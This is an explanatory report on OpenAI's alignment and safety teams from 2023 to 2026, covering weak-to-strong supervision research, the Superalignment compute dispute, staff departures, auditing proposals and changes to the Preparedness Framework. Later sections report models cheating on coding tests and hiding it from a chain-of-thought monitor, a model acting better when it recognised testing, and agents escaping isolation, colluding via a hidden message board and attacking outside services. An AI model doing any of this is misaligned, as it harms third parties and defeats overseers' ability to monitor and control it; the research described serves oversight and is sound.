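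In chess, the student did badly if it was much larger than the teacher, so the team had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which taught the next. This "bootstrapping" resembles a long-standing idea in alignment, that people might align a slightly superhuman system and use it to help align a more capable one. Bootstrapping produced only small gains on language questions and none on reward modelling.

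The weak result on reward modelling mattered most for OpenAI, since that task came directly from how it trained ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably "scale poorly to superhuman models" without new techniques. They also found that when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during training, because the student began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the peak improved the results, but finding the peak required the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman task.

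Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but it may not hold when the supervisors are human. A language model trained on human writing is likely to be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes, but it has had much less practice predicting the errors of a small language model. A superhuman system could therefore learn to tell people what they expect to hear more easily than the student in this experiment learned to imitate its teacher.

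Another problem was that the large model's original training text contained many answers written by competent people, which the model could draw on once it had identified the task. Nobody has written such answers for problems beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues acknowledged both differences and described their methods as proofs of concept that a company should not rely on.

Other researchers have since tried to explain when the effect occurs. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) connects it with earlier work on training models with unreliable labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits come from the weak model and from what the strong model is trained to optimise. The weak model needs to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, so that when it is 80% confident, for example, it is right about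 80% of the time. The strong model should not train for too long on the weak model's labels. Under certain assumptions, the paper proves that for some tasks that involve predicting quantities, the strong model will beat the weak model by at least the amount on which the two disagree.

These results made the 2023 experiments easier to understand. They do not remove the difference between a small model and a human supervisor.

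### The board crisis of November 2023

A month before the paper came out, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it.

The board's complaints concerned Altman's conduct, and nobody has shown that they included the Superalignment budget. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a board member at the time, testified in 2026 that there was no single cause but a pattern related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other.

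Safety was one factor in the board's removal of Altman. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an Atlantic article, says Sutskever told three board members that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". The board had also found that Altman had not been open with it about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases.

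Most of OpenAI's staff rebelled against Altman's dismissal. By 20 November Sutskever had said he deeply regretted his part in it and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He later testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

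Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work. People familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving and no part in directing it, contradicting some reports that he still led it remotely. If they were right, one of the team's two leaders had already stopped leading it when its most famous paper appeared.

### The refused requests for compute

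OpenAI reassessed its researchers' computing budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra capacity, called "flex" compute, for new projects. About six people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team a special allocation to meet the 20% promise. The team got far less than 20% through the ordinary budget, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more.

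Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, according to these sources. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others helped to make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. One source said the shortage had prevented the team from carrying out its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five supported Leike's statement that it got worse in the months before he resigned, and said it worsened after the November 2023 board crisis. Another said the team had struggled for compute from the start. The team could have been short of chips all along and shorter still after the crisis. But if executives were already refusing requests in the summer of 2023, they were not simply punishing Sutskever for turning against Altman. OpenAI was training new models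 and serving a fast-growing number of ChatGPT users, and research with no immediate product was competing for the same chips.

Losing Sutskever would have hurt the team in either case. The sources said he was the only member with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its allocation.

Kahn's sources all agreed that Superalignment never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Most outsiders had understood the promise to mean that the team would have that share from its first year, and the sources' accounts are good evidence that it didn't. The accounts don't settle whether OpenAI broke the promise as written, because under other readings it could have allocated 5% or less in the first year and caught up later. None of the sources gave Kahn a figure for the team's actual share. But a company that intended to catch up would not usually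 turn down small requests from a team so far below the target.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. The company's separation agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Until then, people who knew how much compute the team received had a strong financial reason not to disclose it.

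### The departures of May 2024

Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that the news of Sutskever's departure came on the evening of Tuesday 14 May. On Wednesday 15 May, The Information reported that OpenAI's research division had absorbed Superalignment. Kahn gives a slightly different order, in which Leike announced his resignation on Friday 17 May and OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike had announced his resignation earlier that week and publicly explained it on Friday.

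Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities until they reached a "breaking point".

Altman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had more work to do on safety. In a longer reply, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was then developing than on working out in advance how to control much more powerful ones. They did not answer the charge about compute.

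Altman and Brockman's reply describes a reasonable way to make the next model safer. Superalignment had started from the worry that this approach would eventually stop working, because testers would no longer understand what they were testing. The team had built its main paper on experiments with OpenAI's own models, so Altman and Brockman could not have fairly objected that researchers learn more about future systems from real models than from theory.

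Several safety experts outside the dispute saw merit in the merger. They told The Information that OpenAI may have made a mistake in separating Superalignment from its other researchers, partly because this encouraged an "us-versus-them" attitude. The Information also reported that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power. In late May, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, consisting of four of the board's eight members, including Altman.

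Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in May 2026 that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company was going to dissolve both her team and Superalignment, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The reports from May 2024 are better evidence of when Superalignment ended, since journalists wrote them within days of the event and they agree with each other. Campbell may have been thinking of alignment researchers who had stayed together after the merger, or the newspaper may have combined two closures in its summary.

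Campbell testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI and Altman over the company's move away from its original non-profit form. Sutskever testified in the same trial that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected Musk's claims that month. The verdict did not depend on whether OpenAI had kept its promise of compute.

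### What OpenAI told the senators

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety at OpenAI, including whether the company would honour its 20% compute commitment. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month. He said that OpenAI had promised to provide the compute over several years and had always meant it for safety work across the company, not just for one team. Altman made a similar statement on X, where he put the commitment at no less than 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

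Kwon was right that OpenAI had never promised the compute to the Superalignment team alone. But in 2023 the company had dedicated it to one problem, the alignment of superintelligence, and had described its work on current models, misuse and bias as additional. Kwon's phrase, "safety across the company", includes that additional work, so OpenAI could count the compute it used to test ChatGPT for harmful answers, even though it would have needed to run those tests anyway.

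Altman's version also left out the words "secured to date". Read literally, it was a larger commitment, because a fifth of total compute would grow as OpenAI bought more chips. It also covered far more activities. Neither man disclosed how much compute Superalignment had received. Without that figure and a definition of safety work, outsiders could not check the new version any better than the old one.

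### Where the researchers went

Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI employees, in May 2024. He said his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, the supervision of AI by other AI, and automated alignment research, a programme much like Superalignment's.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. In a deposition in October 2025, he gave a different reason for leaving OpenAI than Leike had. "Ultimately, I had a big new vision," he said, which "felt more suitable for a new company." By then the company had raised more than $3 billion and investors valued it at $32 billion, according to the Israeli technology news site CTech.

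After Leike left, OpenAI put John Schulman, a co-founder who had led much of the training of ChatGPT, in charge of its alignment research. Less than three months later, in August 2024, he also left for Anthropic, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in the field. This is the strongest testimony in OpenAI's favour from anyone who ran the work, though it covers a later and shorter period than Leike's. Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025 and joined Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati had founded.

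In April 2024 OpenAI had already dismissed two members of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Both were among the weak-to-strong paper's main authors. Aschenbrenner later said that the document in question was harmless and that he had angered managers by warning the board about weak security. He later started an investment fund.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who had resigned that spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He thought those who left had given up one by one and had not planned to leave together. Kahn reported that Kokotajlo had told Vox he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly.

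His estimate depends on who counts as an AGI safety researcher, covers several teams besides Superalignment, and leaves out people OpenAI hired later. He also made it after leaving the company. Despite these weaknesses, the named departures make a large loss credible, and Kahn had already counted at least six safety researchers, apart from Leike and Sutskever, who had left in the months before the team closed.

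### OpenAI's alignment research since

OpenAI continued to publish alignment research, including two papers within weeks of the closure. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., June 2024) described a way to break down GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, some of which match recognisable ideas. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (June 2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those of human experts in 63% of cases.

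Both papers followed directly from the July 2023 plan, and Leike co-authored both. The team had done most of this research before the merger, so the papers are weak evidence that the merger worked.

Bowen Baker, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, stayed at OpenAI and in March 2025 published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* with several colleagues. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to read a stronger model's chain of thought and detect cheating on coding tasks, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o did this much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the stronger model's actions.

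They then tried penalising the stronger model for thinking about cheating. When the penalty was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its notes, so the monitor could no longer catch it. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid training directly on the notes, even though this means leaving some undesirable reasoning in place. Like the 2023 experiments, the study examined how a weaker supervisor can oversee a stronger model, but it dealt with a real product and a fault OpenAI had already seen.

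OpenAI has also worked on preventing models from deliberately hiding what they are doing. In September 2025 it and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained a version of OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. In their tests, the model secretly broke rules or withheld information in 0.4% of cases after the training, down from 13%. Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested, since it mentioned this more often after the training and behaved better when it did.

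Manas Joglekar, who also co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, led work on "confessions" that OpenAI published in December 2025. After giving its main answer, a model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there lowers the reward for the main answer. The models usually confessed when they had broken a rule. When they did not, it was often because they had not recognised the mistake.

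This research is closer to current products than the 2023 programme was, as Altman and Brockman had said it would be. OpenAI later had a seven-person group with a similar name, Mission Alignment, but it did not replace Superalignment. Its job was to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

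## OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team five months after it closed Superalignment. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Some of its projects went to a new group, Mission Alignment, which OpenAI had also split up by February 2026. Both groups worked mainly on policy and the company's purpose, whereas Superalignment had done technical research.

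### What AGI Readiness did

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, had worked at OpenAI for over six years and run its policy research. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. They also led the work on its first system cards, OpenAI's reports on a model's risks and tests. Their research covered regulation, AI agents and compute governance, the regulation of AI through control over computer chips. He did not say how much of this they did before the team became AGI Readiness.

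Brundage distinguished OpenAI's own readiness to handle increasingly powerful systems from the world's readiness to manage them, which included regulating OpenAI. He thought the term AGI wrongly suggested a single threshold, so his team was developing a scale of AI levels. A sub-team under Pamela Mishkin studied the economic effects of AI.

Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board, who could accept or ignore his advice. In October 2024 he concluded that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't either. *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*, a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW, quoted this line but left out his qualification that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that being unready now was different from being on course to be unready when it mattered. He thought the remaining gaps were large and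 said he had described them to the executives and board, but he did not list them in public.

### Why Brundage left

Brundage announced his resignation on 23 October 2024 and left two days later. He gave three reasons and said he could not easily rank them.

He wanted more freedom to choose his research and publish it. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not publish on all the subjects he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial about OpenAI but doubted that he had fully succeeded, and he thought people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from a company with money at stake. He had already given OpenAI much of his advice, and thought he could do more from outside to prepare the rest of the world.

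Fortune (2024) pointed out that others at OpenAI had also run into trouble over research. Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Brundage's complaint was much milder than Gebru's at Google. He did not name any paper that OpenAI had blocked, thought some limits were reasonable, and had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules.

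Brundage's statement may understate any disagreements, because he had reasons to be tactful. He thanked Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, for commenting on drafts. OpenAI had also offered his next project money, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, without asking to review what he published, and he had not decided whether to accept. Still, his stated reasons fit what he did next.

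### Where the staff went

OpenAI moved AGI Readiness's economic researchers under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and distributed the rest of the group among other teams. Brundage helped Joshua Achiam take over some of the group's projects for Mission Alignment. Neither Brundage nor OpenAI published a list of who went where.

An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported Brundage's decision and expected his independent research to have a wider effect. OpenAI gave no reason for closing the team, according to heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence*. His resignation alone does not explain the closure, since OpenAI could have appointed another leader.

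Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, resigned later that year. In a message quoted in Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*, she gave his departure and the end of the team as reasons. She had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility that AI systems might be sentient. The team's staff had been reassigned, but in her view their research had not continued, and she could no longer see a place for herself at OpenAI doing that kind of work.

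Obsolete's *End of an Era* called Brundage one of the last of an old guard of safety and governance staff, and described his departure as another sign that OpenAI "as we knew it" was dead. Brundage, however, still recommended OpenAI to most people who wanted to make a difference, particularly in safety and security, though he thought policy research was more often better done elsewhere.

### Brundage's work on auditing

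In 2025 Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank, which he launched publicly in January 2026. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that its purpose is to work out how to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". Fortune (2026) summarised the idea as a view that AI companies should not assess their own work.

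The launch coincided with a long paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Brundage is the first of its 48 authors and the corresponding author, and he and four others are affiliated with AVERI. The co-authors other than Brundage do not necessarily endorse every claim, according to a note in the paper. Brundage had raised the subject in his departure statement, saying he wanted to study how companies could prove that their systems were safe while protecting valuable or dangerous information.

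Brundage and colleagues define an audit as checking whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require secure access to information the developer does not publish.

A company may say that it tests whether each model can help with biological weapons and will not release one that fails. Outsiders can test the released model, but they cannot tell whether the company finished its tests before launch, left out bad results or relaxed the threshold. An auditor could check by reading the records and interviewing the testers. The proposed access also covers how a company allocates its compute, so an auditor could have found out how much compute OpenAI gave to its Superalignment team.

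Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. A model can do harm even if the company uses it only internally, and testing the model does not show whether thieves could steal it or how executives respond to a warning. They also say that a company in a hurry to launch may press its safety staff to narrow their checks or approve a release too early.

They propose four levels of assurance:

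| Level | What it would involve | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, with more claims checked directly | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

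An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. They suggest periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, further reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

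There is some evidence that outside checks work. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But auditors have much less experience examining how an AI company makes safety decisions, which is the more ambitious part of the proposal.

The plan also depends on companies letting auditors in, or on governments and customers requiring it. If only the careful companies take part, they bear the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the others. Auditors may be reluctant to criticise a company that pays them, so Brundage and colleagues call for research into other ways to fund audits. They also suggest a non-profit body to oversee auditors, and compulsory waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditing jobs. Much of their framework does not apply to models that anyone can download.

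In April 2026, Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed the weaknesses of new AI laws in California and New York on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. They also discussed the case for auditing companies instead of individual models. Brundage could now say such things without anyone wondering whether OpenAI had approved them, but leaving the company had meant giving up a job that let him advise its board directly, as well as some information about its newest systems.

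### What Mission Alignment was for

Altman announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, a month before Brundage resigned. Murati, McGrew and another senior researcher, Barret Zoph, announced the same day that they were leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman told staff he would not pretend it was natural for the change to be "so abrupt".

He chose Achiam to lead the new group. Achiam had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and then worked there as a safety researcher. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, his new job was to keep OpenAI's internal culture and operations in line with its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

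The name "Mission Alignment" was confusing because "alignment" usually refers to technical work on models. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) described the team as concerned with the company's AI models, while Platformer described it as promoting the company's mission.

OpenAI's own descriptions of Achiam's job support Platformer's account. *Event Replay* (2025), an OpenAI page about a discussion of the company's mission and its charitable foundation, describes his job as helping with "defining and evangelizing the mission". OpenAI published that description in October 2025, while the team still existed, so the company did not invent it to play down the closure. OpenAI used the same words on a second page, *Event Replay* (2026), which includes a transcript of Achiam describing his work.

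Achiam said he had begun with technical safety research but came to think that some safety questions had no technical answer, because people had to agree on which risks were acceptable before engineers could build a system to match. As head of Mission Alignment, he had concentrated on AI's effects on international security, how charities could use AI, and new kinds of risk that existing safety frameworks might miss.

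The last of these subjects is a kind of safety research, so "promoting the mission" describes the group slightly too narrowly. But OpenAI's descriptions don't connect the group with the training and monitoring methods that the company's technical alignment researchers were developing. There is no evidence that closing Mission Alignment affected those researchers' work.

### The split of February 2026

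Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment in the preceding weeks and moved its seven members to other teams. According to Data Phoenix, a spokesperson said the members were doing similar work in different roles but did not say where. OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

That explanation is plausible. The team had only seven people, there were no reports of layoffs, and its leader moved to a related job. OpenAI had created the team on a day when three senior people resigned, and managers may have later decided that the work did not need a separate team. But the team was supposed to influence the culture of the whole company, which is harder when its members are spread across different teams.

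The split also meant that projects Mission Alignment had taken over from AGI Readiness in 2024 needed a new team after about sixteen months. OpenAI has not said publicly which projects these were or who took them over.

Critics saw the closure as part of a wider change. Data Phoenix noted that OpenAI had already closed Superalignment. Later that month, Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. Dropping that word and then closing the team responsible for defining the mission is an uncomfortable sequence, but no evidence connects the two decisions.

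Writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) gave a harsher account in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*. 吕 called Achiam's next post nominal and wrote that Achiam had lost the right to review new products before launch. That would have been a serious loss of authority if he had held the right, but OpenAI's descriptions of his job do not mention it, and its Preparedness Framework leaves decisions about safeguards to company leadership.

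### The chief futurist

Achiam became chief futurist. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he said he would study how the world would change in response to AI and help people prepare for problems early. Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and intelligence services, joined him.

Their subjects included how AI might interact with world events and other sciences, and the effect of letting a model spend longer on a problem to get a better answer. Achiam expected the latter to affect competition between companies and between countries. If more computing power produces better answers, a country with more chips gains an advantage even if its rivals have equally good models.

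Achiam also wrote a paper on international security with Pruet and two other colleagues. They argued that experts disagree so widely about AI's future effects that the uncertainty is itself dangerous, since governments may misjudge each other's strength. Achiam hoped that he and Pruet would publish something about every two weeks. He called his role "novel and experimental" and said he also liked to join internal discussions about how OpenAI released its technology and "give my two cents".

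In early July 2026, less than six months after taking the job, Achiam announced that he would leave on 24 July. He said that he had no particular reason, had been thinking about leaving for a long time, and believed he could now work for the same mission outside an AI laboratory, according to the Chinese news site The Paper, 秦 (2026), *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*. OpenAI did not say whether it would replace him.

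Achiam's exit has been linked to earlier departures of safety staff and to OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public, but he did not make that link in his announcement. His explanation resembles one of Brundage's, that some of this work is possible outside the company, but he did not complain, as Brundage had, about limits on publishing.

### Strategic Futures

Much of this work now falls to a team called Strategic Futures. Its leader, Dean Ball, announced his appointment in June, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). That was before Achiam resigned, so OpenAI did not set up the team in response. Ball had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies and often criticised both the government and the AI industry.

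Ball described the new team in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that it would be small, report to Kwon, and cover subjects including catastrophic risk, the labour market, relations between AI companies and governments, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In a version published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where he remains a fellow, he added that the team would work on both proposals for legislation and OpenAI's internal governance.

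Ball's role is closer to AGI Readiness than to the futurist's job, because it again combines advice to the company with ideas for public policy. Ball, who now has a role in OpenAI's internal governance, also helped Brundage write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for outside audits. He may not agree with everything in the paper, and OpenAI does not have to take his advice.

On 20 August the team launched a blog. Ball wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that its main question is how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency. Each post represents its author's views, not OpenAI's. That could ease the problem that Brundage described, since the company has less reason to review a post line by line if readers don't take it for official policy. It is not yet clear whether staff can use the blog to criticise OpenAI.

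Ball also expected to work closely with the Preparedness team on internal governance, but by August OpenAI was distributing that team's responsibilities among other groups, as CTech reported.

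## OpenAI's Preparedness team and the dispute of 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested the company's most capable models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. The dispute is hard to settle partly because OpenAI had changed the team's role, leaders and structure several times since 2023, so it is unclear what the team consisted of by then.

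OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023. In a paper for that autumn's British summit on AI safety, OpenAI wrote that the team would do research and monitoring to support a planned set of rules on catastrophic risk, and that its Safety Systems team would continue to work on the safety of models before and after release. Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from MIT, led the Preparedness team, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*.

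### How a test result becomes a decision

The rules followed in December 2023, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). They covered any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The process worked like this:

1. OpenAI sorted the risks into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people.
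2. The Preparedness team tested each model without safeguards, using versions specially trained for the misuse in question, to find out the worst it could do. It repeated the tests during training, including whenever the effective compute more than doubled.
3. The team rated the model low, medium, high or critical in each category. It then ran the same tests on the model with safeguards and rated it again.
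4. Every month the team reported its results and any recommended precautions to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board.
5. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from across the company, assessed the case, and its chair sent a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.
6. The chief executive, or someone he had designated, made the decision. The board could reverse it.

OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

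OpenAI illustrated the process with an invented case that resembles the events of 2026. In it, the Preparedness team discovers a better way to prompt a model, predicts that the next model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, and asks for an urgent review. The advisory group and the chief executive agree with the forecast, and OpenAI stops training the new model until safeguards bring the risk down to high.

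OpenAI's leaders could also decide without waiting for the advisory group. The Preparedness team still had some influence because it chose how to measure the danger and sent its monthly report straight to the board. This direct reporting made it harder for executives to withhold a bad result from the board.

### What changed in 2025

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The second version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion to its other policies and made nuclear weapons a subject for further research. It also dropped the low and medium ratings. A model is now rated "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger and "Critical" if it would create an unprecedented kind of danger.

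In cybersecurity, for example, a model that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is rated High. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. In 2023 the first of these tests required working attacks "across all software projects", so the new wording lowered the threshold.

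OpenAI now begins with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group also considers other evidence, so a high score alone is not enough to conclude that the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory experiment or an assessment by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the protection against each and the remaining risk. The group then recommends a release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

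OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, and its rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

These changes affected the Preparedness team more than anyone else in the process:

| Task | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests and report the results | Preparedness team, monthly | No team named; a report before each covered release |
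| Ask for an urgent review | Preparedness team | OpenAI, with no team named |
| Recommend what to do | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decide | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Review the decision | Board | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee |
| Practise for emergencies | Safety drills at least once a year | A lower priority than continuous testing of safeguards |

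The 2025 version assigns the Preparedness team no duties at all. OpenAI could therefore disband the team without breaking or amending its published rules.

The standard for safeguards also became harder to check. In 2023 OpenAI planned to repeat the original tests on the model with its safeguards in place, but it later called this method flawed. It now examines how well each safeguard works. This makes sense because a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may still answer when a user finds a way round the refusal. But the safeguards must only "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it had to announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully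 increasing the overall risk and remain stricter than the rival.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Obsolete reported. He pointed to OpenAI's earlier promise to test versions of a model specially trained for dangerous tasks. The new rules mention such training only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it independently.

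### The team's three leaders

None of the three people known to have led the team held the post for a full year. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Mądry to AI reasoning research without announcing it, days before five US senators wrote to Altman about safety. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point nobody else working on safety at OpenAI had any real power.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. Candela gave up the role in spring 2025. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team because he wanted to return to hands-on work after years in management. An OpenAI spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, which the company published the day after his post.

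The spokesperson also told Obsolete that OpenAI had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Sixteen months later, the Financial Times reported a very similar arrangement as the end of the team. Either OpenAI had brought the work back into one team in the meantime, or the team it supposedly disbanded in 2026 was already loosely organised.

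In February 2026, OpenAI again put someone in charge of Preparedness, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). After about five months, he moved to research on the implications of AI that improves itself, a narrower job but one that concerns one of the three dangers the framework tracks.

### July 2026

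By 11 July OpenAI was merging its safety and research divisions. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. OpenAI was replacing his role with an executive position covering both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left that summer after less than a year.

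The same month, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to reveal their full ability. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

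The agents also broke into four other services. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had collaborated for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

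OpenAI had described this danger in its 2025 framework, where it warned that a model with strong cyber abilities that could act alone for long periods might bypass the isolation and monitoring meant to contain it, and so undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk. The framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned models before any large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

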